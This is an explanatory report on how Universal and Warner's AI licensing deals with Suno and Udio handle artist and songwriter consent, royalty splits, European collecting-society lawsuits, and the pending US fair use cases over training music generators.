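Featured artists with Universal and Warner can refuse to let an AI product use their voices, but they have no clear public guarantee that anyone will ask them before a model trains on their recordings. The singer of "Ferry at Six" could stop Starstruck from offering her voice, but her label could still license the single to train the model behind it.

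### What the promises cover

Two weeks before the Udio deal, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff that the company would get an artist's consent before licensing a model that used the artist's voice or produced new songs that "incorporate" the artist's existing songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy*. In May 2026, he said of Universal's Spotify deal that name, likeness and voice "are all opt in", and added, "That's religion", Music Business Worldwide reported.

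In November 2025, Kyncl made a narrower promise for Warner. New AI songs would use the "name, image, likeness or voice" of an artist or songwriter only if that person opted in, according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy* (2025). Warner's deal with Suno a few days later extended the opt-in to compositions.

| Deal | Training on a recording | Use of a voice or likeness | Reworking a known song |
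|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | No clear promise to ask the artist | Artist must agree | Needs consent, but Universal hasn't said exactly whose |
| Warner and Udio | No promise to ask the artist | Artist must agree | Songwriters must agree |
| Warner and Suno | Warner chose the music | Artist must agree | Songwriters must agree |
| Believe and Suno | Only music from participating artists and labels | Artist can choose to take part | Artist can choose to take part |

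Sources disagree about whether Universal's artists can refuse AI training. Planet Money says Universal lets them opt in or out, but Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) says that the majors "are not seeking general consent" before they license music for training. Planet Money may have been describing the choice to join Udio's new platform, which Radio X reported would be opt-in for Universal's artists and songwriters. Artists can have that choice without having any say over what music trained the platform's model.

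Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) takes Grainge to mean only clear reworkings of existing songs, which is the more natural reading. But someone could argue that every song a model generates "incorporates" the songs it trained on, in which case Universal would need consent for training too.

It also points out that Universal almost certainly needed consent for both uses anyway. Imitating a singer's voice may violate her publicity rights, which record contracts don't usually transfer in full, and most publishing contracts require a songwriter's approval for an adaptation. The promises are still worth having, because publicity law varies from place to place. But Universal and Warner gave up little by making them, and the promises generally don't extend to uses the labels think they can license without artists' consent.

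Neither company has said whether an accidental soundalike counts as using a voice. A Suno user might ask for a breathy alto over piano and, without typing her name, get a voice very close to that of the singer of "Ferry at Six". The major labels complained in 2024 that the older models could imitate Bruce Springsteen convincingly. An opt-in system can keep a singer off a list of available voices, but a general model might still sound like her.

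Warner's promise about reworked songs is also of limited use to a singer who didn't write her own hit. She could object to a remix that kept her vocal, but probably not to one that replaced it with another singer's.

### Artists who don't control their masters

An artist who has signed away control of a master recording needs some other ground for refusing. Some established artists have contracts that require their approval for certain uses, such as advertising or sampling, but those clauses may not cover AI training. An artist who owns the masters and only licenses them to a label is better placed to refuse, unless the licence already allows training.

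New artists may find it harder to refuse. According to Music Business Worldwide, Billboard reported in April 2026 that clauses letting labels use recordings for AI training had begun to appear in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France. An unknown singer with only one offer is unlikely to turn it down over such a clause.

An independent artist on TuneCore has a clearer right to keep a song out of Suno's models than a star signed to Warner does. Believe, TuneCore's owner, said that only music from participating artists and labels would be used in the models. If an artist is signed to a small label that Believe distributes, though, the label may make that choice.

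### Heirs and divided bands

The promises don't specify who decides for an artist who has died. Presumably the estate does, but its legal power over a voice depends on state law, and not every state protects a voice after death. The NO FAKES bill in the US Congress would create a federal right over digital replicas that heirs could hold for up to 70 years. The bill had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by June 2026 but was not yet law, according to Huxiu's *三大唱片与AI音乐公司和解* (2026), a Chinese commentary. It would help an estate block a clone of a singer's voice, but an estate that wants to block the use of old masters for training is bound by whatever contract the singer signed.

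US copyright law lets authors and their heirs take back rights that the author signed away in 1978 or later, generally after 35 years. The law excludes work made for hire, and labels and artists have long disputed whether that includes albums.

The Music Artists Coalition asked in 2025 what would happen if the performers or songwriters on one song disagreed about taking part, Complete Music Update reported. Universal and Warner haven't published an answer. Suppose the singer in a four-piece band wants to join Starstruck and the drummer doesn't. The singer can probably license her own voice without him. But a remix of the band's recording also uses his drumming, and if it needs everyone's agreement, he can stop the other three from earning anything from it. If a majority is enough, the others can let fans rework his playing against his wishes. The band may have an agreement about voting, but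 an old one is unlikely to mention AI.

If the members wrote the song together, US law normally lets any co-owner grant a non-exclusive licence without the others, who are entitled to a share of the money. The Trichordist's *The AI "License" That Isn't* warns that one co-writer's signature can therefore leave the others practically unable to sue.

### Can an artist withdraw later?

Neither Universal nor Warner has published a procedure for withdrawing consent. Withdrawing a voice from a service like Starstruck should be technically simple, because Udio could remove the singer from the menu the same day. Udio could also delete songs fans have already made with her voice, since those songs are meant to stay on the platform, but it hasn't said it would. Nobody can recall a song once a user has downloaded it from Suno.

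Withdrawing a recording from training is much harder, because no particular group of the model's parameters contains "Ferry at Six". The developer has these options:

- **Retrain from scratch without the recording.** This removes its direct influence, but it is expensive, so the artist would normally have to wait for the next model.
- **Make the existing model "unlearn" it.** The developer trains the model a little further so that it gets worse at reproducing the recording. This is cheaper but may leave traces that are hard to find.
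- **Filter the output.** Software blocks songs that match the recording too closely. The model itself doesn't change.

The Trichordist warns about licences that require an AI company to retrain only a few times a year, perhaps twice. An artist who withdrew just after one retraining would then wait about six months for the next. It also warns about promises not to sue that outlast the licence. It doesn't attribute these terms to Suno or Udio, so they are terms to look for in a contract rather than evidence of what Universal or Warner signed.

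However, its suggestion that retraining won't remove a work is too pessimistic. Methods that avoid full retraining may well fail, but a model trained from scratch without a recording can't have learned from it directly. It could still learn something indirectly, for example from songs generated by an older model that was trained on the recording.

If Suno's account of its training is right, a Universal artist's old singles are no longer in the training set for its v6 model. But v6 uses what Suno learned from its earlier models about technique and users' preferences, according to Axios. Users presumably formed some of those preferences while listening to songs from the unlicensed models. No artist can opt out of that connection between their recordings and v6, though it is faint and nothing like keeping a copy.

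Artists can't easily check whether Suno trained on their music. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, points out that Suno's launch announcement didn't say which catalogues it had used or how much of them. A Warner artist who objects to training may therefore not know whether their own work was included.

Even if one artist withdrew all her music, it would hardly change what v6 can do. Withdrawing might matter a great deal to her on principle, but it won't protect her from competition with AI songs unless a very large number of other artists withdraw too.

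### From protesting against AI companies to protesting against labels

Artists' groups first aimed their campaigns at technology companies. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Artists Rights Alliance, a US musicians' group, published an open letter signed by more than 200 artists, including Billie Eilish and Nicki Minaj. The estates of Bob Marley and Frank Sinatra also signed. The signatories told companies to stop using AI to "infringe upon and devalue the rights of human artists", according to RTTNews. Merritt, the alliance's co-chair, later helped organise "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a campaign supported by Cyndi Lauper and Bonnie Raitt. The campaign urged AI companies to seek licences and partnerships, as Suno and Udio were by then doing with some labels.

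The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, an open letter from February 2026, was harsher. Merritt signed it along with six others:

- Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition
- Helienne Lindvall of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance
- David Lowery, a musician who edits The Trichordist
- Blake Morgan, an artist and producer who runs ECR Music Group
- Abby North of North Music Group
- Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute

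They called Suno a "smash and grab" business and told artists not to trust it. They wanted AI services to prevent the mass distribution of generated songs. They answered Sinclair's complaint about walled gardens by saying that gardens have walls to keep out animals looking for a free lunch. They didn't oppose all AI, and wrote that many musicians were embracing "responsible AI".

Complete Music Update noted that the letter did not account for Warner's deal with Suno, by then three months old, or the licensed models that Suno had promised. Suno has since launched those models and capped downloads, so the letter is out of date on how Suno trains. Its complaint about past copying still stands, because a later licence can settle the legal claims but doesn't change the fact that Suno didn't ask permission first. According to Complete Music Update, Suno's investor pitch deck put its spending on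 computing at $32 million and on training data at $2,000.

By June the groups were complaining about labels and publishers too. Thirty-one organisations eventually signed the European Music Managers Alliance's open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They include the Artists Rights Alliance, the Music Artists Coalition, the Black Music Action Coalition, Songwriters of North America, and Britain's Featured Artists Coalition and Ivors Academy, as well as managers' groups from Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

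The letter says that major labels and publishers have been writing to artists and songwriters to tell them they "will be opted in to AI-related uses by default". That is the opposite of an opt-in in the usual sense, since the artist hasn't agreed to anything. The signatories want companies to commit publicly to these rules:

- No default opt-ins. Consent must be active and specific to a purpose, and must not last forever.
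- No AI clauses as a condition of signing a contract, and no penalty for refusing.
- No use without fair pay and full information, including the split between creator, label and AI company, how long permission lasts, and how to withdraw it.

The letter doesn't quote the notices or name the companies that sent them, so it is hard to tell how common such notices are. MMF Aotearoa (2026), the New Zealand managers' group, adds that companies asking for consent often ask only about the voice, not about feeding the music itself into a model. That matches what Universal and Warner have said publicly.

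Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said the groups wanted from labels the "same courtesy" that labels demand from AI companies, and added, "These rights are not yours to sell." She is largely right about voices, but her claim is much weaker for a master that the artist has signed over, at least in the United States, where musicians have almost none of the moral rights that the letter mentions. Those rights are stronger in countries such as France, where authors can't sign them away. But her fairness argument doesn't depend on who owns the copyright, and a label could ask artists for permission even where the law doesn't require it.

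The IFPI, the recorded music industry's global trade body, replied that its members had "sued infringers, pushed for legislation, and developed new licensing models" to protect creators, Music Week reported. The IFPI didn't say whether its members would ask artists before licensing music for training.

### The case for taking part

Some musicians like the tools. Townsend, the Mississippi rapper who invented the singer Solomon Ray, told WBUR that Ray never gets sick and "can work faster than I can work", though he also understood why artists would be afraid. Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at Berklee College of Music, sees generative AI as another tool, one that streamlines work and lets more people make music. Ali Gatie, who lets fans remix his songs on Suno, would like to be paid for it.

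These examples show real demand from musicians, but none of the people in them was defending how Universal and Warner handle consent. A producer can enjoy using Suno and still want the label to ask before handing over old recordings. Gatie's example favours an opt-in, because he chose to let fans remix his work.

Kyncl told Warner's staff in September 2026 that licensing was the "most effective lever" for protecting artists and songwriters, though legislation and lawsuits still mattered, according to Axios. Suno's history partly supports him. Suno trained its first models without asking anyone, so an individual artist's refusal would have achieved nothing. Warner's deal got those models retired and limited most downloads. If a court decides that training is fair use, artists who refused could find their recordings in a model anyway, with no payment and no say over how people use the model.

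That is a good reason for labels to negotiate licences, but not for them to leave artists out of the decision. Suno says it built v6 without any recordings from Universal or Sony, so it could surely manage without recordings by the Warner artists who said no. Believe's arrangement suggests that a company can give artists a choice about training and still make a deal.

A major label gets a better price for a whole catalogue than for one with unpredictable gaps, and tracing every artist or heir takes time. These are reasonable objections to requiring a signature for every old recording, but they don't excuse a label from telling living artists in advance and letting them opt out before the next model is trained.

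Music Business Worldwide has heard that Warner also took equity in Suno, according to its article *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*. If that is right, Warner gains as Suno becomes more valuable, whether or not its artists do. An artist who thinks Suno's growth will hurt her therefore has good reason not to leave the decision to Warner.

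## What do songwriters want, and how does their position differ?

Songwriters want the same disclosure and consent as featured artists, but they also want half of the AI licensing money to go to compositions. If an AI company sets aside a fixed sum for music, whatever goes to compositions comes out of the share for recordings. So songwriters are competing with labels, and sometimes with performers, as well as with Suno and Udio. In Europe, their collecting societies, which license songs in bulk and distribute the fees, have also sued Suno.

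### Who can license a song

Training copies both the composition and the master recording, so an AI company needs permission for each. A master usually has one owner, but the composition "Ferry at Six" has two writers. They may have different publishers, and a publisher normally licenses only its own writers' shares.

Universal, Sony and Warner each own a major publisher as well as record labels. Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay with 50/50 split* (2026) notes that Udio's deals with Universal and Warner cover both their labels and their publishers, but that many of the two companies' recordings contain songs belonging to other publishers. Udio therefore also needs licenses from independent publishers and from Sony's publishing arm, with which it has no deal.

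In many countries the right to copy a song for training belongs to a collecting society, not the publisher. The majors can generally license only some of their songs directly, mostly British and American ones. In the United States the best-known societies, ASCAP and BMI, license public performances but not copying, so an AI company has to get permission to copy from the publishers.

Suno's position on songs is less clear than Udio's. Warner's announcement of the Suno deal didn't say that the licence covered its publishing business, but Complete Music Update's *Indie publisher trade body says members should reject AI deals* says the licence did cover it. Even if so, Warner's labels release many songs that Universal or Sony publishes. Brody has said that v6 contains no data from either company. If he meant their publishing arms too, Suno had to leave out all of those Warner recordings. If he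 meant only their recordings, v6 could have been trained on songs whose publishers never agreed.

### Why the split matters

About 80% of what streaming services pay the music industry goes to recordings and 20% to songs, according to Complete Music Update's *ECSA calls for transparency over the major's AI deals* (2025). This split goes back to the CD, for which the label got most of the money. The first download deals started from those terms, and streaming deals later gave songs a somewhat larger share.

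In the United States, federal judges on the Copyright Royalty Board set the rate for songs. The headline rate for 2026 is 15.3% of a service's revenue, though the full formula is more complicated. Labels negotiate their own rate and typically get more than half of revenue.

Publishers do better relative to labels overall than they do in streaming. US publishers earned $7.3 billion in 2025, compared with $11.5 billion in wholesale revenue for recorded music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US music publishing revenues hit $7.3B in 2025, NMPA reveals*. But publishers' income includes money from film and television licences, and from AM and FM radio, which pays for songs but not for recordings.

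Songwriters have also learned that the value of a percentage royalty depends on which revenue is counted. In 2024 Spotify reclassified its Premium subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which lowered what it owed for songs. The National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), the US trade body, says the change has cost songwriters and publishers almost $480 million, a figure it attributes to Spotify's estimates. An AI company that sells editing tools and song generation in one subscription could similarly argue that only part of the price is for music.

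No US government body sets a price for AI training, so publishers can refuse a bad offer, which they generally can't do with streaming. They would lose that option if a court decided that training is fair use.

The major music companies own both labels and publishers, which creates a conflict of interest. Complete Music Update explains that record contracts often pay artists a minority of the income, while publishing contracts pay writers a majority. A company that owns both businesses therefore keeps more of each dollar that goes to the recording. In a hypothetical case where the performer gets 20% of the recording's share and the writers get 75% of the composition's share, the company keeps 80 cents of each dollar that goes to the recording and 25 cents of each dollar that goes to the composition.

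| | 80% to the recording | 50% to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Label keeps | $64 | $40 |
| Performer gets | $16 | $10 |
| Publisher keeps | $5 | $12.50 |
| Songwriters get | $15 | $37.50 |
| Label and publisher together | $69 | $52.50 |

The parent company keeps $16.50 more under the 80/20 split. If another company publishes the song, the parent keeps $24 more.

The singer of "Ferry at Six" wrote half the song, so she would get $28.75 in total under an equal split, compared with $23.50 under 80/20. A singer who doesn't write would get $6 less. Session players could also lose if the AFM wins them a percentage of the labels' licence income.

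This shows only what the majors stand to gain. Neither Universal nor Warner has published how its Suno or Udio money is divided between recordings and songs.

### What songwriter groups are asking for

In November 2025, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) asked the majors to disclose the terms they had agreed to on songwriters' behalf and to treat songs and recordings equally. It pointed out that the majors had long demanded transparency from AI companies. It also wanted European regulators to examine how the deals affect competition.

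Other groups made similar demands. *World's music creators unite in call for major label GenAI deal transparency*, a joint international appeal led by Music Creators North America, called disclosure the first step toward fair pay. Wally Badarou, president of the African Music Academy, said in a statement published by CIAM, an international council of music creators, that AI was using "the works embodied in the masters" but that their creators had again been left out of the bargaining.

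IMPF, which represents independent music publishers worldwide, urged its members to refuse any AI deal that gives songs less than 50%. It was worried about timing as well as fairness, because the majors usually sign first and an AI company may then tell everyone else that it has already promised most of its music budget to the labels.

IMPF also argued that the composition, "not the master recording", is what makes music valuable to a generator. This overstates the case, because a model could learn melody and harmony from sheet music but not how a distorted guitar or a breathy alto sounds. It can learn all of this from recordings. Nobody can reliably measure how much the composition and the recording each contribute, so a 50/50 split is best understood as a fair convention for two rights that the developer needs. The case for 80/20 is weaker because that split comes from a business that had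 to press and ship discs.

Songwriters want a separate say over training, too. Warner's promise to them covers the use of their compositions "in new AI songs", as Kyncl put it in a quote in TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*. It isn't clear that this includes training a model on them. Roberto Neri, chief executive of the Ivors Academy, the British songwriters' association, wants writers to have "the ability to give or withhold consent" and clear information about proposed deals, Complete Music Update reported. For now, a writer whose publishing contract left them the copyright and hired the publisher only to administer it is in a much better position to refuse than one who signed the copyright over.

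Tiffany Red's question about her share of the settlement money for "Replay" is harder to answer for a songwriter than for a performer, because the labels' 2024 lawsuits claimed infringement only of master recordings. Universal could say that Udio's compensation was for copying recordings and that none of it belongs to songwriters. But Universal also licensed its songs to Udio in the same deal, and it would be surprising if Udio had paid to settle claims over its past copying of recordings but left itself open to a lawsuit over the songs.

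BMG, a German label and publisher, was more explicit when it signed with Suno in August 2026. It said the deal would pay artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" and settle Suno's earlier use of BMG's recordings and publishing works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. Its songwriters therefore know that the settlement covered songs, but not the amount or their share.

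Three North American groups, including the Songwriters Guild of America, also raised concerns about equity in Fair Trade Music International's *Indie music creators led by SGA, SCL and MCNA demand fairness*, citing news reports that the majors might be receiving it from the AI companies. Shares could be even harder for songwriters to claim than cash, because a parent company might hold them without assigning any to its publishing business.

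### What the publishers have won

The NMPA has given the most concrete response to the demand for parity between songs and recordings. On June 10, 2026, its president, David Israelite, announced a licence with Udio that any member in good standing could join, and said a similar one with Klay would follow. He said the deals valued songs and recordings equally.

Complete Music Update took this to mean that AI income would basically be split 50/50. A more cautious Billboard report, republished by the NMPA (2026), says that Israelite promised publishers equal pay for training but didn't address pay for outputs in his speech.

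A lower rate for outputs than for training could cost songwriters a lot of money. As a hypothetical example, suppose Udio pays $10 million for training and $90 million for what fans make. If half of the first sum but only 20% of the second went to songs, they would earn $23 million, or 23% of the total, which is barely better than streaming. Udio may well have agreed to equal pay for outputs, but songwriters would need to see both rates to judge the deal.

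The opt-in is also for publishers. If a songwriter's publisher joins, whether the songwriter has a say depends on their contract, and it isn't clear how much of the agreement publishers will show their writers. The deal was still a gain, because it showed that an AI company that had already signed with two majors would agree to pay equally for songs and recordings used in training. Kobalt's songs and Merlin's recordings reportedly earn about the same under earlier deals with ElevenLabs.

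Suno was absent from the NMPA's announcement, as The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* noted. Israelite said that suing "bad AI actors" didn't conflict with licensing good ones, and that the NMPA would do both. Laurent Hubert, Kobalt's chief executive, similarly said that songwriters relied on the company to protect them and find them new opportunities, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

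Universal and Warner have both promised songwriters a share of AI revenue, but those promises don't answer ECSA's question about the split.

### GEMA's case against Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025 over the compositions, not the recordings, of six songs. The songs were "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Alphaville's "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

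Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs. According to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, Suno took them from YouTube by "stream-ripping" (saving a stream as a permanent file) and bypassed the site's technical protection to do so.

GEMA tried to show that Suno's models had retained the songs by giving versions 3.5 and 4 prompts containing a song's title, lyrics and style. It ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted the results most similar to the originals. Because the prompts included the lyrics but not the melodies, matching lyrics prove very little and similar melodies are much better evidence. But the closest of up to 176 attempts doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy, and neither did the labels' targeted prompts in 2024.

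The court made three main findings:

- **Training and the model.** Suno's models had memorised the songs. Storing such a model on German servers amounted to copying them, even though people could hear them only through the generator. German law permits some copying for data mining, but the court held that this covers analysis, not keeping works in a form that the model can reproduce. Suno also couldn't use the exception because it had obtained the songs unlawfully.
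- **Training in the United States.** The court decided it could rule on this as well. It applied American law and rejected Suno's fair use defence, a question still before American judges.
- **Outputs.** Suno, not the person typing the prompt, was responsible for the copies. By offering them through its service, it was also making the songs available to the public without permission.

Suno had argued that GEMA designed its prompts to provoke infringement. The court called the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the outputs to the training data and the model's design. A prompt that includes a song's full title and lyrics is not very open-ended, but the court's conclusion about responsibility is sensible, since a user can't get a melody out of a model unless the developer's training put it there.

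The court ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs, including in the United States, and to stop copying them in its models and offering them through its service. Suno must also disclose the extent of the infringement and pay damages, which the court hasn't yet set. GEMA may have trouble enforcing the American part of the order, because US courts don't automatically enforce foreign injunctions.

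Suno said it was considering an appeal and that the ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and US law (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). The judgment was not yet final in mid-August. OpenAI is appealing an earlier Munich ruling that GEMA won over song lyrics in November 2025.

Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the ruling treats unlicensed training as infringement where the model reproduces the works in response to fairly simple prompts. A model that had learned from "Rasputin" but couldn't reproduce it would be a different case. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the ruling more broadly, as confirmation that AI companies need a licence for the society's repertoire. In England, the High Court found no memorisation in an image generator that Getty Images had sued over,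 though that decision is also under appeal.

Suno retired its older models in September, and GEMA would need new evidence to show that v6 had memorised anything. Retiring the older models doesn't remove Suno's liability for them. If the ruling survives, it also gives songwriters a public finding that Suno owes money for copying particular songs, which Universal's and Warner's private settlements don't provide.

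### Koda's case in Denmark

Koda, which represents 52,000 Danish composers, songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. It alleges that Suno trained on Koda members' music without permission, hid which works it had used, and can imitate those works in its outputs. Koda (2025) named songs including Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and MØ's "Final Song".

Nielsen points out in *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music* that the Danish court, which hadn't decided the case when the Munich ruling came out, doesn't have to follow that ruling. It may still find the German reasoning persuasive, because both countries' copyright laws implement the same European rules. Canada's society, SOCAN, filed its own claim against Suno on September 2, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026).

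These societies can do what an individual songwriter usually can't afford to, and they don't need a major label to share the proceeds. But their interests aren't purely those of writers, because their members also include publishers, some of them owned by the majors.

### STIM's published licence

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, has published the terms of an AI licence on its website. It launched the licence in September 2025 with a limited repertoire and one AI music service, Songfox. Songfox is a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and new songs. STIM normally licenses only compositions, but this first version also covers the master recordings for a selected catalogue.

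STIM charges for training, for offering the service to users, and for distributing the generated music on services such as Spotify. It does so because, according to its explanation of the licence, a song is copied once for training but keeps adding value each time someone uses the model. STIM told Euronews (2025) that AI companies pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, with some of the value paid upfront for training. The fee depends partly on how many works the developer uses and the size of its business, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*.

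STIM divides training money equally among all the works in the licence, and output money according to software estimates of which works influenced each generated song. If the estimates aren't reliable enough, it will instead divide the output money according to how the service used the works in training.

If a developer paid $1 million to train on 10,000 works, for example, each work would earn $100, shared between its writers and publishers. "Ferry at Six" would earn the same as a song that nobody had streamed in years. This method is crude, but it doesn't favour songs merely for being famous, and any member can check the arithmetic.

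STIM's *License for AI services* sets other conditions that songwriters might want from Suno and Udio:

- A developer needs a new licence to retrain its model or train it further.
- The service must label its output as AI-generated, and that output mustn't erode the royalty pool that pays for conventional music.
- Large advertising campaigns and uses in film, television or radio need a separate agreement.
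- The developer must use attribution software that STIM has approved and send it the results.

The last condition makes the licence difficult to apply to existing models, because the developer has to build Sureel's software into the training process. STIM described Sureel as neutral when it launched the licence. Warner has since agreed to buy Sureel, but STIM's terms allow it to approve another provider.

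STIM hasn't published its fees or revenue percentages, so even its members can't predict their income from the terms. But it has published the rule for dividing the money, which Universal and Warner haven't done for their songwriters.

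## What is happening in the copyright cases that the deals did not end?

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio. The labels filed one lawsuit against each company in 2024 and another in 2026. All four cases depend mainly on whether fair use lets a company train a music generator on recordings it hasn't licensed, and no American judge has decided that yet. Independent musicians have also sued both companies, and a group led by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell is suing Suno for exploiting artists' identities.

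| Case | Court | Recordings | Maximum damages for copying | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (2024) | Boston | 560 | $84 million | Motions on fair use due by June 22, 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (2026) | Boston | 60,202 | $9.0 billion | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Sony v. Udio (2024) | New York | 333 | $50 million | Udio owes Sony a sample of its logs by December 18 |
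| Sony v. Udio (2026) | New York | 30,117 | $4.5 billion | Udio has filed its answer |

### How the lists of recordings grew

In 2024 the labels could only infer which recordings Suno and Udio had trained on, so they listed a sample. The older Suno case now covers 560 recordings, down from the 662 reported when Warner was still a plaintiff.

The labels later got to examine the training data. According to Sony's complaint of July 2026, they examined Udio's data in secured rooms at the office of Udio's lawyers. They made an audio fingerprint of each file, and Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, compared it with fingerprints of the labels' catalogues. Sony says they found hundreds of thousands of its recordings this way.

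The labels asked to add tens of thousands of recordings to the existing cases, but both judges refused because of the extra work and delay. Judge Hellerstein turned Sony down on June 29, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the Suno cases, refused Universal and Sony on August 18. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reported that he wrote Suno was "entitled to a timely resolution" of its fair use defence. Both judges said the labels could sue separately over the extra recordings. Sony sued Udio again on July 20, and Universal and Sony sued Suno again on September 18.

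Sony has put its list of recordings in the Udio case on the public docket, so session players who worked on Sony records can check it for titles they played on. The AFM is still trying to get a comparable list of the recordings that Universal and Warner licensed.

### The fair use arguments

Suno and Udio have to prove fair use, since it is a defence. A judge weighs four factors together instead of counting how many favour each side:

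1. why the defendant used the work, and whether the use was commercial
2. what kind of work it is, for example creative or factual
3. how much of it the defendant copied
4. whether the use harms the work's market or reduces its value

The fair use factor that most favors the AI companies is the purpose of the use. Under this factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. Udio says it copied recordings in "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" to create a new product that doesn't infringe. Nobody buys or listens to the training copies, which the companies use to train the software on what a bass line or a chorus usually sounds like.

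Sony replies that the copying produces more music for the same listeners. It quotes David Ding, Udio's chief executive at the launch, who wanted the output to be "indistinguishable" from the work of professional producers. It also quotes his successor, Sanchez, who said in May 2026 that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. The labels rely heavily on a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair.

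Suno cites two 2025 rulings on books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. In one, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. In the other, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. Alsup's reasoning depended partly on Claude's output not resembling the authors' books, and Suno's songs resemble the records it trained on much more than a chatbot's answers resemble novels. But Universal and Sony say they aren't currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe. They are suing over the copies made for training, which makes their case more like the authors' than the difference in outputs suggests.

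An earlier ruling favours the labels. *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing search tool. Suno similarly used the labels' products to build a competing one. However, Ross's tool returned existing legal texts rather than generating new ones, so the AI companies can reasonably argue that their tools are more transformative.

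The next ruling on music could come from California, where publishers are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that the judge appeared open to the fair use defence at a hearing in October 2026. At a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

The second and third factors probably won't decide the case. Recordings are highly creative, which helps the labels on the second factor, but judges seldom give that factor much weight. Suno and Udio copied whole tracks, which would normally count against them on the third, but they can argue that a model needs whole tracks to learn how songs develop and that the public never receives the copies. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted a similar argument about whole books, so a judge who finds the training transformative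 will probably also excuse the amount copied.

### Harm to the market

The labels could prove harm under the fourth factor in three ways. The most familiar is substitution, where someone plays a near-copy of "Billie Jean" instead of the original. Substitution would be hard to show on a large scale, and the labels aren't currently claiming it against Suno.

Another issue is dilution, the possibility that millions of AI songs could take listeners and income from human musicians even if none of them copies a particular record. Alsup compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing books, and thought neither was a copyright harm. Chhabria thought dilution could defeat fair use, but criticised the authors in his case for presenting "weak" evidence of it, Law360 reported.

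Chhabria is more persuasive on this point. Unlike a schoolchild, an AI music generator can produce thousands of songs in a morning, and the statute covers effects on the market without limiting them to direct copies. The labels still need the evidence that the authors lacked. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), their new complaint cites a report by Deezer, a streaming service, that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. Upload counts don't measure listening, so the labels' experts will have to show lost streams or lower prices. Their first reports are due on January 28, 2027.

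The third kind of harm is lost licence fees, and the deals are evidence on this point. Suno has argued throughout the litigation that no viable market exists for licensing recordings as training data, but both Suno and Udio have since signed several licences. Sony says Udio's licences confirm that a working market exists and that Udio knows it needs permission.

It would be hard for either company to keep arguing that no market for training licences can exist. But the labels also have to show that the law entitles them to be paid in that market. If training is fair use, Suno needs no licence, and the labels haven't lost a fee they were owed. If losing a possible fee were enough to defeat fair use, any copyright owner could do so by naming a price. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' claims about lost training licences for roughly this reason.

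The argument has better prospects in New York. In 1994 the federal appeals court there ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles without paying. By then publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to copy, and the court counted the lost fees as harm because the market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Udio's judge has to follow that decision, but Suno's judge, who is in Boston, does not. The recent deals may therefore be a bigger problem for Udio than for Suno, although Udio has signed with more of the industry.

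Sony's other inference, that Udio took licences because it knew it needed them, is weaker. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission before parodying "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court refused to hold that against them because they might only have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Udio was already being sued, so it had even more reason to make a deal. Its deals with Universal and Warner also cover artists' voices and remixes, so the price covers more than training. Deals with companies that never sued, such as BMG's with Suno, are better evidence of an ordinary market, though BMG was also settling a claim over past use.

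### The fight over Warner's contract

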